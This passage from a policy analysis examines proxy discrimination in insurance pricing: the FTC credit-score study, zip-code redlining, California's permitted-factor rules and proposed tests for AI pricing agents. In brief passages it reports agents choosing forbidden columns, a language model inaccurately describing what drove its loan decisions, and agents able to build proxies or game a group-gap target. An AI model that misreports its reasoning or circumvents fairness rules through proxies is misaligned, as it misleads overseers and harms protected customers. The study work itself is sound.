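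A ban on proxies is also harder to check. Tracing each feature to its source would not flag the email provider, because the insurer may lawfully hold that information. Reading the code would not help either, because the effect depends on the customers and the fitted weights. Measuring the effect requires data on the protected attribute, which the agent may not have.

A pricing agent without those data would face a similar problem to the bank agents that could not count days. It might recognize that surnames reveal ethnicity, but it could not calculate how much of the weight on commuting comes from ethnicity. Agents would therefore probably be worse at keeping proxy effects out of prices than their low violation rates on clear, checkable rules suggest.

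### Designing the missing experiment

Researchers could test this directly using customers whose true costs they know. They could take a large set of real insurance records, assign each customer to an artificial protected group, and simulate claims using a formula like the one for the commuters. The data would include a real risk factor that is more common in one group, a variable that affects no one's costs, like the email provider, and two columns that reveal the group only in combination. The agent would receive the records without the protected attribute and try to predict claims as accurately as possible.

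The simplest outcome to measure is how much of the forbidden difference between groups returns in the prices. In the invented population, the average gap is $60 when commuting has only its own effect, and $260 when the insurer uses the protected attribute directly. If the agent's prices produce a gap of G dollars, the recovered share is

R = (G − 60) / 200

| Final model | Average gap | Recovered share |
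|---|---|---|
| Commute at its own effect | $60 | 0 |
| Commute, with the protected attribute left out | $132 | 0.36 |
| Commute and email provider | $166 | 0.53 |
| Commute and the protected attribute | $260 | 1 |

This number can be misleading on its own. A model that charged $100 for the email provider and nothing for a long commute would also produce a gap of $60, so its recovered share would be zero even though its only surcharge was a pure proxy effect. The researchers should therefore also change one fact at a time in the customers' records and see how the price changes. Changing the email provider should not affect the price, and adding a long commute should raise it by $100.

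Different agents would receive the same data with different instructions:

- no mention of a ban;
- a ban on using the protected attribute;
- a ban that also covers proxies and explains its purpose;
- the same full ban, but only in a compliance manual among the agent's files;
- the full ban in the instructions, with data on the protected attribute that the agent may use only for testing.

The last version would help researchers distinguish an agent that ignores the ban from one that lacks the information to follow it. They should also record whether an agent without that information asks for it or warns that it can't tell whether its model complies.

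An agent could get a perfect result on proxies by charging everyone the same, so a second population would be used to test for excessive caution. Commuting would have the same link to group membership, but the groups would have equal costs once commuting was taken into account. Commuting would then have no proxy effect, and removing it would make prices less accurate for no benefit.

Column names also matter. In a small test by Bao and colleagues, an agent chose a forbidden column in three of five runs when the names were clear, and in all five usable runs when they were meaningless or misleading. The pricing experiment could use real place names with simulated claims, so that a language model could use its knowledge of those places to recognize proxies or build them. Repeating the experiment with meaningless names would show how much that knowledge mattered.

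The test would need many customers and many runs. With too few policies for scoring, the email provider's absence from the final model would mean little. About 100,000 policies would be enough in the invented population. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate the runs needed per version as 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)². If the recovered share had a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 64 runs per version, or 320 for all five, which is about the size of their main airline comparison.

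If the full ban lowered the recovered share even when the agent had no data on the protected attribute, instructions would be a useful control for insurers that don't hold such data. If the share fell only when the agent could test its model against the attribute, those insurers would need to obtain the data or have someone else run the test.

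## Actuarial justification and the dispute over credit scores

An insurer or regulator can ask for evidence that each variable belongs in the price, instead of telling an agent which variables to avoid. US insurance law already does this when it requires price differences to reflect expected losses. Actuaries call the supporting evidence actuarial justification. In practice it has meant a correlation with past claims, preferably one that persists when the model includes other rating factors. Regulators have sometimes also wanted a plausible explanation for the correlation, but have rarely asked for proof that the variable causes claims.

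Insurers can justify using credit-based insurance scores by showing that they correlate with claims, without explaining why. Fair Isaac, a company known for lending scores, introduced a score for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. To build a score, developers look in customers' credit reports from the start of a period for items that predict claims during it. Late payments, heavily used credit cards and recent applications for credit usually make a score worse, while older accounts make it better. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), the fifteen largest US car insurers, with 72% of the market, were all using such scores.

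### A correlation without a known cause

In 2003, Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, to study whether credit scores predicted claims and whether they acted as a proxy for race. Five insurers with 27% of the car insurance market supplied records of 1.4 million policies, covering 2.3 million vehicles, in force between July 2000 and June 2001. For most of its analysis, the FTC drew a smaller sample and added each customer's race or ethnicity, mainly from Social Security records. It had no data on customers' own incomes, so it used the median income of their neighborhoods.

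The FTC sorted customers by score into ten equal groups, or deciles. On collision coverage, which pays for crash damage to the customer's own car, insurers paid an average of $279 per car per year in the lowest-scoring decile and $108 in the highest. On property damage liability, which pays for damage the customer does to other people's property, the averages were $119 and $63. After the FTC accounted for age, driving history and other standard factors, the lowest decile still cost insurers 1.7 times as much as the highest on this coverage. But even the lowest decile made only about 12 collision claims per 100 cars per year, so most people with very low scores made none in a given year.

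There were several explanations for the link between credit scores and claims. A cautious person may take care of both their money and their car. Someone in financial trouble may be a distracted driver, or may claim for minor damage that a richer person would pay for themselves. People with low scores may also drive each car more or spend less on maintaining it.

The FTC tested only the maintenance explanation. If neglected maintenance were the main reason, scores should matter much less for newer cars, which have had little time to deteriorate. Among the oldest cars, the lowest score decile cost 1.81 times as much as the highest. The ratio was 1.64 for middle-aged cars and 1.68 for the newest. Maintenance might therefore explain a little of the link, but not most of it. The FTC concluded that it could not tell which explanation, if any, was correct.

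Most states let insurers use the scores anyway. By June 2006, 48 states had some rule on insurers' use of credit information, but only Hawaii, California and Massachusetts effectively banned it for car insurance. Elsewhere, insurers could charge people more based on a correlation that nobody had explained.

### How much of the effect came from race

Half of Black customers scored in roughly the bottom quarter of the overall distribution, and half of Hispanic customers scored in the bottom third. Age, sex and neighborhood income explained only a small part of these gaps.

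The FTC first checked whether credit scores predicted claims among customers of the same race or ethnicity. If the scores had been only a proxy for race, they would not have predicted claims within a single group. They did so within every group, so they were not purely a proxy.

A partial proxy effect was still possible if the groups' claims costs differed for reasons that the other rating factors did not capture. The FTC found large differences of this kind. In models without credit scores, insurers paid out 48% more for Black customers than for otherwise similar white customers on bodily injury liability, 43% more on collision, and 63% more on comprehensive coverage, which covers theft and damage from causes such as vandalism and hail. There was no significant difference on property damage liability.

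The FTC then fitted its models with and without race, ethnicity and neighborhood income, and compared the weights on the score. In the invented population, the same comparison showed the weight on a long commute falling from $220 to $100. The table shows the cost of the lowest decile as a multiple of the cost of the highest.

| Coverage | Without race, ethnicity and income | With them | Share of the extra cost that disappeared |
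|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury liability | 2.20 | 2.10 | 8% |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 | 10% |
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 | 22% |

On property damage liability, adding these variables slightly increased the lowest decile's relative cost, which is the opposite of a proxy effect. The figure for comprehensive coverage is the least reliable because the FTC measured each area's risk by its property damage claims, which are a poor guide to car theft. Race may have picked up some of the variation in local theft rates, so a model with better theft data might have shown a smaller drop.

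The FTC also found that using the scores raised the predicted claims cost of Black customers by an average of 10% and of Hispanic customers by 4.2%, while lowering it by 1.6% for white customers and 4.9% for Asian customers. When the FTC used the score weights from the models that included race, ethnicity and income, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. The proxy effect therefore accounted for about a ninth of the increase for Black customers and a sixth for Hispanic customers. The remaining 8.9% increase for Black customers is a disparate impact that would persist even if an insurer removed the whole proxy effect.

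The proxy effect was small despite a 43% difference in collision costs because it also depends on how well the score predicts race, and white customers were the majority in every decile, even the lowest. Suppose a group makes up 10% of all customers, with 27% of its members in the lowest decile and 3% in the highest. The group then makes up 27% of the lowest decile and 3% of the highest, so δ in the omitted-variable formula is 0.24. In a city where the group is half of all customers and has the same pattern of scores, it would make up 77% of people with scores that low and 22% of people with scores that high, so δ would be 0.55. An agent that fitted a separate model for the city could therefore produce more than twice the proxy effect, even if the difference in cost between the groups was the same, so a small national average doesn't rule out a larger effect in one city.

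The study may also have underestimated the effect nationally. The Social Security records did not give a precise race or ethnicity for many older people, so the FTC assigned them probabilities. Errors in these probabilities usually leave some of the effect of race in the weight given to the score. The study also used neighborhood income as a rough substitute for a person's own income, so it can't show how far scores act as a proxy for being poor.

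The FTC found a proxy effect for credit scores and for three of the four other rating factors it tested: the riskiness of the area, past claims, and how long a customer had been with the company. For Hispanic customers, controlling for race, ethnicity and income reduced the effect of the area measure from 3.3% to 2.2%, a proportionally larger drop than for credit scores.

### Building a less discriminatory score

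Congress also wanted to know whether a different score could predict claims about as well with smaller gaps between groups. The FTC started with 180 variables from credit reports and built a baseline score from the 15 that best predicted claims after accounting for other rating factors. Six of the 15 concerned late payments and other failures to pay debts. The score predicted claims well. On bodily injury liability, the lowest-scoring decile cost more than three and a half times as much as the highest.

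The FTC then tried several ways of reducing the gaps. It rebuilt the score with race, ethnicity and neighborhood income in the model, so that no credit variable would be selected merely as a proxy for them. It also built a score using only white customers, so that differences between racial and ethnic groups could not affect the weights. Finally, it built a score from variables that helped predict claims but did little to predict race or ethnicity.

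| How the FTC built the score | Variables shared with the baseline | Prediction of claims | Black customers in the lowest decile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictors of claims (baseline) | 15 of 15 | Strong | 27% |
| With race, ethnicity and income in the model | 13 of 15 | About as good | About the same |
| White customers only | 7 of 15 | About as good | About the same |
| Avoiding variables that predict race | No variables directly about late payments | Much weaker | 14% |

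The score built with race in the model used nearly the same variables as the baseline, even though those variables could no longer gain predictive power by standing in for race. This is strong evidence that the baseline did not depend mainly on inferring race. Removing a proxy effect may also do little to change a group's average price. Late payments predicted claims among white customers too, and they were more common on Black customers' credit reports, so a score that kept late payments for their own link to cost would keep much of the gap between the groups.

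The last score reduced the gap by giving up useful information. The FTC said its failure to find a score that was both accurate and more equal was not definitive, but did "strongly suggest" that none was readily available.

### The objections and the insurers' case

The Federal Trade Commission voted 4–1 to issue the report, with Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour dissenting. Consumer and civil rights groups rejected it the day it came out and asked Congress to ban credit scoring in insurance. Their statement, *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (Consumer Federation of America, 2007), compared the study to research on smoking's health effects that used data selected by tobacco companies.

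This objection has some basis. The five insurers had already supplied the same information for an earlier study that insurance trade associations commissioned. The FTC compared the insurers' claims figures with an industry database and found broadly similar patterns. But the database covered the same customers and belonged to ChoicePoint, a company that sold insurance scores, so the comparison couldn't show whether the insurers had supplied a fair selection of policies. However, insurers would have had difficulty choosing records that gave a convenient answer about proxies, because the data on race came from the government.

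The Consumer Federation of America and its allies also objected that the FTC had endorsed the scores without explaining why they predicted claims. They argued that, by that standard, insurers could set prices by hair color. They were wrong to say that there was scant evidence of a connection with losses, because several datasets had shown a strong correlation. But as their example shows, a correlation test would allow pricing by hair color if hair color predicted claims, and it might well predict them because it reveals ethnicity or age.

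The groups also cited a Missouri study that, by their account, found race was the best single predictor of a person's insurance score. This is compatible with the FTC's results, because the finding concerns how well race predicts scores, while a proxy effect depends on why scores predict claims.

Other critics told the FTC that the scores penalize people for a medical or economic crisis, or for mistakes in their credit reports. The FTC accepted that some safe drivers have low scores and would pay too much. Any rating factor has this problem, but a driver can at least understand why an accident affects the price.

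Insurers argued that the scores bring each price closer to the customer's expected cost and so reduce the amount that careful drivers pay for others. The FTC estimated that using scores would lower predicted costs for 59% of customers, typically by 13%, and raise them for 41%, typically by 16%. Insurers also described accurate prediction as an important form of competition. In the early 1990s, Progressive used better risk prediction to find customers whom other companies were overcharging, and won some of them with lower prices. Many competitors responded by using credit scores more.

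The FTC thought customers as a whole might benefit from credit scoring, for instance because insurers would be more willing to cover higher-risk people, but it received little hard data on how much. Competition also made oversight harder. Some states required insurers to make their scoring models public, and insurers told the FTC that most companies used different models in those states to avoid revealing their best ones.

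### Restrictions and proposals in 2026

Many state rules on credit scores follow a 2002 model law from the National Conference of Insurance Legislators. It forbids insurers from refusing a policy or raising a rate solely because of credit information. It also requires insurers to tell customers when their credit has counted against them, recalculate the price if the credit report turns out to be wrong, and file their scoring models with the state. By 2006, according to the FTC, 27 states had adopted this law or a very similar one. The ban on using credit alone does little to constrain pricing models, because they nearly always use other variables too.

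Davidson (2026) reports in *Dems cite climate concerns to probe insurers' use of credit scores* that seven states ban insurers from raising home insurance rates because of homeowners' credit history. Ontario has a similar ban for car insurance.

An agent can get around a ban on credit scores the same way it can get around a ban on race, by using proxy variables. Whether a customer pays monthly, misses a payment or has let an earlier policy lapse may reveal a lot about the customer's credit. Like a long commute, these variables can also have a real link to cost.

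In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Ayanna Pressley and 18 other Democrats in Congress questioned six large home insurers about their use of credit scores. According to Davidson, the lawmakers accused insurers of sometimes blaming rate increases on climate disasters alone and concealing the role of credit scores. Disasters could justify a higher average price in a state, but an insurer needs separate evidence to justify charging two neighbors with similar houses different amounts.

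Missouri proposed stricter rules for car insurance in November. *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul* (Romero, 2026) reports that the state would require actuarial justification for all rates by 2028 and stop insurers from charging drivers more after accidents that were not their fault. The new rule would also define when car insurance rates are unfairly discriminatory (Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance, *Summaries of Proposed Rules*). An existing rule already restricts some rate increases after not-at-fault accidents, but it would cover only policies issued or renewed before January 1, 2028 (Missouri Code of State Regulations, *Rate Increases*).

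The proposal combines both meanings of unfair discrimination. Drivers who have been hit by someone else may be more likely to claim again, perhaps because they drive on dangerous roads. A surcharge could then be actuarially justified, but Missouri would still forbid it. If correlation were enough to justify a rate, a general duty to justify rates would probably change little for credit scores, since insurers have had evidence of that correlation for more than twenty years.

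### What a correlation test misses

A correlation test provides little protection against proxies that an agent finds, because the agent has already selected its variables for their correlation with claims. In the invented population, the email provider has no effect on anyone's costs, but customers who use it average $156 a year more in claims than those who don't. A model that also included the commute would still show a difference of $88. With 100,000 policies, that estimate would be more than four standard errors from zero and would easily pass an ordinary significance test.

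The FTC's check within racial groups would catch this variable, because its effect disappears within each group. But an agent could accidentally get a proxy past that check. Suppose it builds a feature that gives each customer one point for a long commute and another for using the provider. In a model without the protected attribute, each point adds $138 to the expected claim cost. Within either group, each point adds only $50, because only the commute has any effect. The feature predicts claims in both groups, so it is not purely a proxy, but $88 of the $138 is a proxy effect.

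A credit score combines many variables in a similar way, so the whole score's ability to predict claims within each group is weak evidence about any one part. The FTC avoided this problem by measuring how much the weight on the score changed when race was added to the model, and by rebuilding the score with race included. The same methods would expose the agent's feature, since its weight would fall from $138 to $50. But the insurer would need data on the protected attribute and a valid estimate of how much of the change could be due to chance.

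Correlations can also weaken over time. When the FTC examined claims from the six months after its main study period, credit scores were noticeably less predictive for collision coverage, perhaps because the scores were out of date. An insurer that let an agent keep revising its model would need up-to-date evidence for old variables as well as evidence for new ones.

### Reasons written by an agent

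Regulators could ask insurers to explain why a variable correlates with claims, as well as show that it does. Finding an explanation used to take some effort, and an actuary who couldn't think of a sensible one might have dropped the variable. A language model can produce a reasonable-sounding explanation for almost any correlation, but that explanation isn't evidence. If people who use an old-fashioned email provider had more claims, the language model might suggest that they are slow to adopt new technology, including cars with automatic braking. If the same people had fewer claims, it could suggest that they dislike change and drive cautiously.

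Reviewers who demand a plausible reason for each variable can also reject good ones. In the FTC's baseline score, one variable improved a customer's score for late payments on one kind of account, which looks absurd in isolation. Another variable already penalized late payments in general, and this one reduced the penalty for a kind that was less closely linked to claims. Agents that build many overlapping features will probably produce more cases like this, where a weight makes sense only alongside several others.

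An agent's account of its own reasoning may also be inaccurate. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) had five language models classify 1,000 loan applicants from an old German dataset as good or bad risks. They fitted a regression to each model's decisions to estimate how much each characteristic had influenced them. They could compare these fitted weights with the importance each model reported giving to each characteristic.

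Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, although its fitted weight on that trait was low. On average, the language models put less weight on foreign-worker status, sex and marital status than the bank's historical decisions had. When Weller and Barkett told the models how the bank had weighted each characteristic, the models relied more on legitimate factors such as the applicant's checking account, but not more on the protected traits. Claude's fitted weight on foreign-worker status fell from 0.15 to 0.03, compared with 0.13 for the bank.

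So Claude overstated its use of a protected trait, which is less worrying than hiding it, but an insurer that relied on such statements would have been wrong about what drove the decisions. The experiment is limited as evidence about pricing because the models judged applicants directly instead of building a predictive model, and their accuracy was close to chance. The regression could also have missed cases where a trait mattered only in combination with another factor.

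If a pricing agent delivers a GLM, anyone can read the fitted weights without asking the agent. The weights don't show why a variable is in the model, so the agent's statements matter more there.

A better standard would require testable explanations. For example, the maintenance theory implied that credit scores should matter less for newer cars, but when the FTC tested this, the data mostly contradicted it. If an agent said that the email provider predicted claims because its users drove older cars without automatic braking, the insurer could check whether the effect disappeared among cars with automatic braking.

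The insurer would have to choose the explanation and the test before looking at the results. An agent that tried 20 worthless explanations, each with a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that passed. Testing the chosen explanation again on new data would help, but the variable could still be a partial proxy.

### Searching for better alternatives

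Agents could be more useful for the other part of the FTC's work, the search for a less discriminatory model. There are about 3 × 10²¹ ways to choose 15 variables out of 180, and the FTC reported on only a handful of scores. An agent couldn't try every combination either, but it could try many thousands and use different types of model. The FTC's failure to find a good alternative in 2007 is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

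An agent could also search in a better way. The FTC looked for variables that did little to predict race, but the gap between groups depends on the whole model. Two variables linked to race in opposite directions might largely cancel out. An agent could instead give each complete model a penalty:

total penalty = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

Here λ determines how much accuracy the insurer will give up to reduce the gap. The insurer can instead set a maximum gap and look for the most accurate model that stays within it, as the FairAgent software did. Both approaches require data on the protected attribute, at least while the agent is comparing models.

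Deciding what counts as equally accurate is the hard part, because very different prices can have almost the same average squared error. The table gives figures for the invented population.

| Basis of the price | Average gap between groups | Increase in average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Commute, with the protected attribute left out | $132 | None |
| Commute at its own effect of $100 | $60 | 0.04% |
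| Same price for everyone | $0 | 0.13% |

Charging for the commute according to its own effect cuts the gap by more than half and loses almost no accuracy. This looks like the kind of alternative Congress asked the FTC to find. But an agent allowed to lose 0.2% of accuracy could also charge everyone $550 and ignore the real cost of commuting. Insurers would do better to judge alternatives by how well they separate low-cost customers from high-cost ones. The FTC did this when it compared the costs of its lowest and highest deciles, and by that measure its most equal score was clearly worse.

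A long search can also find a small gap by chance, especially if the data include few customers from a minority group. The insurer should measure the gap again on customers whose data were not used in the search.

The insurer also needs to specify which difference the agent should reduce. If it asks only for a smaller gap between the groups' average prices, the agent could charge $100 for a long commute and give users of the email provider a $100 discount. Because 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 use the provider, the discount would close the remaining $60 gap. It would also make the price depend on a pure proxy for group membership, this time in favor of the costlier group. An insurer that wanted to remove proxy effects would have to reject that model, even though the two groups would pay the same on average.

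## Zip codes and limits on what a model may use

Where someone keeps a car affects how much it costs to insure, because heavy traffic causes more accidents and because theft, hail and flooding are more common in some areas than others. Location therefore tends to pass a test of actuarial justification. It is also one of the best-known proxies, because many American cities are still segregated and an address often indicates the resident's race. Some regulators have responded by limiting the information that insurers may use, either by banning particular inputs or by publishing a list of permitted ones. An insurer could limit a model-building agent's inputs in the same two ways, or have software screen them.

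### Redlining and rating territories

Between 1935 and 1940, the federal Home Owners' Loan Corporation drew maps of many American cities to help loan officers decide which properties were worth financing. It colored the lowest-graded neighborhoods red, and people sometimes trace the word "redlining" to these maps. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* quotes the 1940 entry for East Garfield Park in Chicago, which described the area as "threatened with negro encroachment".

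That same year, the insurer Travelers refused to cover the car of Thurgood Marshall, later a Supreme Court justice. The company said this was because he lived in a "congested area", meaning Harlem, and not because he was Black. Marshall concluded that such refusals were almost impossible to challenge in court, because insurers usually gave a technical reason. Congestion does cause accidents, so the stated reason was plausible whether or not it was the real one.

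Most car insurers now divide a state into rating territories, each with its own multiplier. In 1969, Illinois began letting insurers change their prices without prior approval, and they soon split Chicago into four territories, which raised premiums in Black neighborhoods. One undertaker told a Senate hearing that the premiums on two personal cars had risen from $450 in 1970 to $950 in 1971.

In 1972, Illinois required each insurer to charge a single territorial rate for bodily injury coverage throughout Chicago. The law did not cover property damage, which drivers must also insure, so insurers could still vary that rate by location within the city. In a 2016 filing, Geico set its base rate for property damage at $753 in East Garfield Park's zip code and $376 in Lake View's, which is mostly white. Insurers had recently paid out an average of $92 a year per car for property damage in East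 Garfield Park's zip code and $104 in Lake View's.

### Comparing premiums with local losses

In 2017, the news organization ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports published an investigation, which included Geico's rates, into whether higher losses explained the higher premiums in minority neighborhoods. They asked every state for insurers' payouts by zip code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied them.

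In *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, ProPublica collected each company's liability premium in each zip code for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record who drives about 13,000 miles a year. It measured an area's risk by its average loss, the total all insurers paid for liability claims there divided by the number of insured cars. For each company, it then fitted one curve relating premiums to average losses in minority zip codes and another for the remaining zip codes, and compared the two curves' average predictions in high-loss areas.

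| State | Companies charging over 10% more in minority zip codes with similar losses |
|---|---|
| Illinois | 33 of 34 |
| Missouri | 21 of 25 |
| Texas | 9 of 18 |
| California | 8 of 21 |

The states are not strictly comparable, partly because the reporters defined a minority zip code differently from state to state. The Illinois figure also depends heavily on Chicago. State Farm's main company charged 19% more in minority zip codes across the state, but about the same in minority and other zip codes within Chicago. Like many insurers, it charged high premiums throughout the city, which contains a third of the state's minority neighborhoods.

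James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, argued that the reporters had compared one driver's premium with the losses of a whole neighborhood. In Insurance Journal's *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017), he gave an example in which people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost $200 to insure and those who drive 5,000 miles cost $100. If everyone in a minority zip code drives 5,000 miles, the average loss there is $100. An insurer that correctly charged a 10,000-mile driver $200 there would appear to be charging twice the local risk.

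The reporters did compare zip codes with similar losses, but a version of Lynch's objection still applies. Suppose a second zip code also has an average loss of $100, because its residents drive 10,000 miles each on much safer roads. A 10,000-mile driver should then pay $200 in the first zip code and $100 in the second, even though the two zip codes have the same average loss.

In a reply published by Carrier Management (2017), ProPublica and Consumer Reports said they had repeated the analysis for more than 40 types of driver and found similar results. They also pointed to the losses Nationwide had disclosed for California. Using those losses instead of the state's figures increased the gap for one Nationwide subsidiary from 14% to 21%. This is a good answer to another of Lynch's criticisms, that a company's losses can differ from the average for all insurers. It does not address the mileage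 problem, because Nationwide's figures were also averages for whole zip codes, and each imaginary driver was the same in every zip code.

Mileage or another factor that insurers already price could explain the results if people in minority zip codes drove less, or were otherwise safer, than people in white zip codes with similar losses. Neither side published the data needed to check this. The investigation is therefore strong evidence that many premiums did not closely follow local losses, but weaker evidence that particular drivers paid more than they cost to insure.

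Even premiums that matched local losses exactly could contain a proxy effect. Suppose everyone in the invented population has a short commute, and where people live has no effect on their claims. The average cost will be $560 in an area where 80% of residents belong to group 1, and $440 in an area where 20% do. An insurer that charged each area its average cost would pass ProPublica's test, but the whole $120 difference would be a proxy effect. The Federal Trade Commission found that its measure of area risk was partly a proxy, which suggests that this happens to some extent in practice.

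### Banning an input by name

In 2019, Michigan lawmakers banned car insurers from using zip codes to set prices, along with sex, marital status, home ownership, education, occupation and credit scores. The Markup's *Why Stopping Algorithmic Inequality Requires Taking Race Into Account* reports that, after the reform, the state's most expensive rates were still in the neighborhoods with the most Black residents. Insurers could still use insurance scores calculated from credit reports, because these were technically not credit scores.

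Higher claims might justify some of those rates, so the pattern doesn't prove that insurers overcharged anyone. But the law left them other ways to price by location. In The Markup's *Michigan's Fair and Reasonable Reforms Allowed Car Insurers to Charge More* (2024), a critic named Heller explains that activists had long used "zip code" as shorthand for territorial pricing in general. The legislature banned only the use of zip codes, so an insurer can still define nearly the same area with census tracts or map coordinates. An agent could switch from one to another in a few lines of code.

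### California's permitted factors

California voters took the opposite approach in 1988, when they passed Proposition 103. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, says that insurers must base car insurance rates on these factors, in decreasing order of importance:

1. the customer's driving safety record;
2. the number of miles driven each year;
3. years of driving experience;
4. other factors that the insurance commissioner adopts by regulation and that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss.

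Using any criterion without approval counts as unfair discrimination, even if the insurer has good evidence that it predicts claims. Under *Section 2632.4* of its Code of Regulations, California also forbids any rating factor based "in whole or in part" on race, language, religion, national origin or several other traits. This ban is useful because an insurer could define a permitted factor so that it depends on a forbidden trait.

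Location is an optional factor in California, and insurers can use it only in a simplified form. Hunstad (1996), in *Methodology and Data Used to Develop the California Private Passenger Auto Frequency*, explains that the state wanted location to matter less. Insurers may use a zip code's average claim frequency and average claim size, and may sort zip codes into at most ten bands on each measure. A zip code's name, coordinates and neighbors have no direct effect on the price.

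The state also limits how much each factor may affect prices. California Code of Regulations' *Section 2632.8* defines a factor's weight as

weight = base rate × Σᵢ Eᵢ × |Rᵢ − R̄|

Here Rᵢ is the multiplier for category i, Eᵢ is the share of insured cars in that category, and R̄ is the average multiplier. The weight is therefore the average amount, in dollars, by which the factor moves a premium up or down. The driving record must have the largest weight, followed by mileage and then experience. Each optional factor must weigh less than experience.

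Suppose the base rate is $500, and one location factor multiplies it by 1.40 for half of all cars and by 0.60 for the other half. The factor's weight is $500 × 0.4, or $200. If driving experience has a weight of $120, the insurer could move the location multipliers halfway to the average, to 1.20 and 0.80. The location weight would then fall to $100, which complies. Drivers in the expensive areas would pay $600 instead of $700, and everyone else would pay $400 instead of $300. If the original multipliers were accurate, people in the cheaper areas would now be subsidizing people in the expensive ones.

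An insurer may also comply by increasing the weight of driving experience, which would leave the effect of location unchanged and make experience count for more than the claims data support. It is not always clear which drivers would be subsidizing which under the rules, as the California Court of Appeal remarked in *Spanish Speaking Citizens' Foundation, Inc. v. Low* (2000), a dispute over how to calculate the weights.

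The California Code of Regulations also requires insurers to estimate the multipliers one factor at a time, starting with the three mandatory factors and finishing with location. Each factor can explain only the cost differences that the earlier ones leave unexplained. This reduces the weight of location, but it also means that effects location shares with earlier factors can be attributed to those factors.

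Suppose that z in the invented population now marks people who live in a certain area, instead of people who use a certain email provider, and that the area still has no effect on claims. If the insurer estimates the weights on commute and area together, it charges $188 for a long commute and $88 for living in the area. If it estimates the commute weight first, it charges $220 for a long commute and about $77 for living in the area. The weight on location is lower, but the average gap between the groups rises from $166 to $178.

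A driving record could absorb the effect of location in the same way. Some neighborhoods have more police, so equally fast drivers can have different records. The California Legislature's *Consumer Driving Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that did not pass, cites a study of several cities by Cai and colleagues. They found more speeding stops in neighborhoods with more non-white residents, even after adjusting for how fast people drove there. The driving record, which California requires insurers to weigh most heavily, may therefore be a partial proxy for race.

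### What each kind of list costs

A list of banned variables removes little information that is useful for predicting claims. The insurer loses whatever only the banned variable could provide, and its other variables recover some of the rest. The recovered information improves accuracy, but it includes the proxy effect that the ban was meant to prevent. Insurers can also try a new variable immediately, but a regulator who objects to it has to discover it, understand it and add it to the list.

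A permitted list reverses this burden, because an insurer has to ask before using anything new. The list can also shrink. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Guide to Removing Gender as a Rating Factor from Personal Auto Programs*, insurers could no longer file rating plans that used gender after January 1, 2019. The California Department of Insurance (2019) argued that pricing by traits drivers can't control may treat equally careful drivers differently.

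A permitted list probably reduces accuracy more, since it excludes useful variables that have not been approved. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much accuracy California has lost. In the 2017 investigation, California's insurers had fewer large disparities than insurers in the other three states, but the states differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence of the list's effect.

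It is easier to see how California's list holds back new ideas. Since 1989, California insurers have had to judge a customer's driving safety from state records of convictions and at-fault crashes. In other states, insurers can also use telematics, which means devices or phone apps that record driving behavior such as speed and hard braking. The 2026 bill would have let California drivers opt in to telematics. Its supporters noted that, in the study by Cai and colleagues, speeding measured by telematics was unrelated to a neighborhood's racial makeup. If so, California's list has kept out a variable that could be both more accurate than the required driving record and less of a proxy for race.

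The Consumer Federation of America objected in its letter *Oppose AB 311* that the bill did not require tests for unfair discrimination, and Consumer Watchdog objected to secret scoring models. A telematics score can combine hundreds of measurements, including when someone drives, so permitting "telematics" as a single factor could allow many variables at once. In August 2026, a Senate committee held the bill back, which effectively killed it for the year, according to Capitol Weekly's *Driving data bill stalls…again*.

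Permitted lists become more attractive when an agent builds the model. A regulator could review the few new variables a person might propose in a year, but an agent can propose thousands in a day, and a banned list would allow all of them by default. A permitted list still has to specify the form each variable may take. The 2017 investigation found that some California insurers with large disparities had grouped sparsely populated zip codes together, some using a clustering algorithm. The grouping often assigned those areas, which tend to be whiter, lower risks than the state's data suggested. An agent could try thousands of such groupings and keep the one with the best score.

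### Screening columns automatically

An insurer with hundreds of data columns might prefer software that flags the likely proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test of this kind for lenders. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

The test examines one feature at a time and looks for any value, or range of values, where members of a protected group are unusually common. Let π be the group's share of all customers, and let B be the strength of evidence required for a flag. If B is 10, a customer in the range must have 10 times the usual odds of belonging to the group. In odds, that means

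share in range / (1 − share in range) ≥ B × π / (1 − π)

Solving for the share gives the threshold:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Sharma uses B = 19 as an example, which gives these thresholds:

| Group's share of all customers (π) | Share within a range that triggers a flag (T) |
|---|---|
| 3% | 37% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 80% | 99% |

Under a fixed threshold of 95%, a feature would need evidence of strength 614 to trigger a flag for a group that makes up 3% of customers, but only 4.75 for one that makes up 80%. Features that reveal membership in small minorities would therefore almost never trigger a flag.

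For a feature with categories, such as occupation, the software calculates the group's share in each category. For a numeric feature, it must first divide the values into ranges, such as ten with equal numbers of customers. Smaller ranges can reveal smaller concentrations of the group but produce more false alarms. A range containing one customer always has a share of 0% or 100%. Sharma therefore recommends comparing the threshold with the lower end of the share's confidence interval.

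Testing for the most revealing range of a feature's values catches proxies that an average would miss. In one simulation, a group made up 20% of the population but was heavily concentrated in one tenth of a feature's values, near the middle. The group's measured share there was 86%, high enough to be flagged, but the feature's overall correlation with group membership was only 0.02. In an old census dataset, the test flagged household servant jobs as a proxy for being a woman. Only 242 people had that job, but 94% of them were women.

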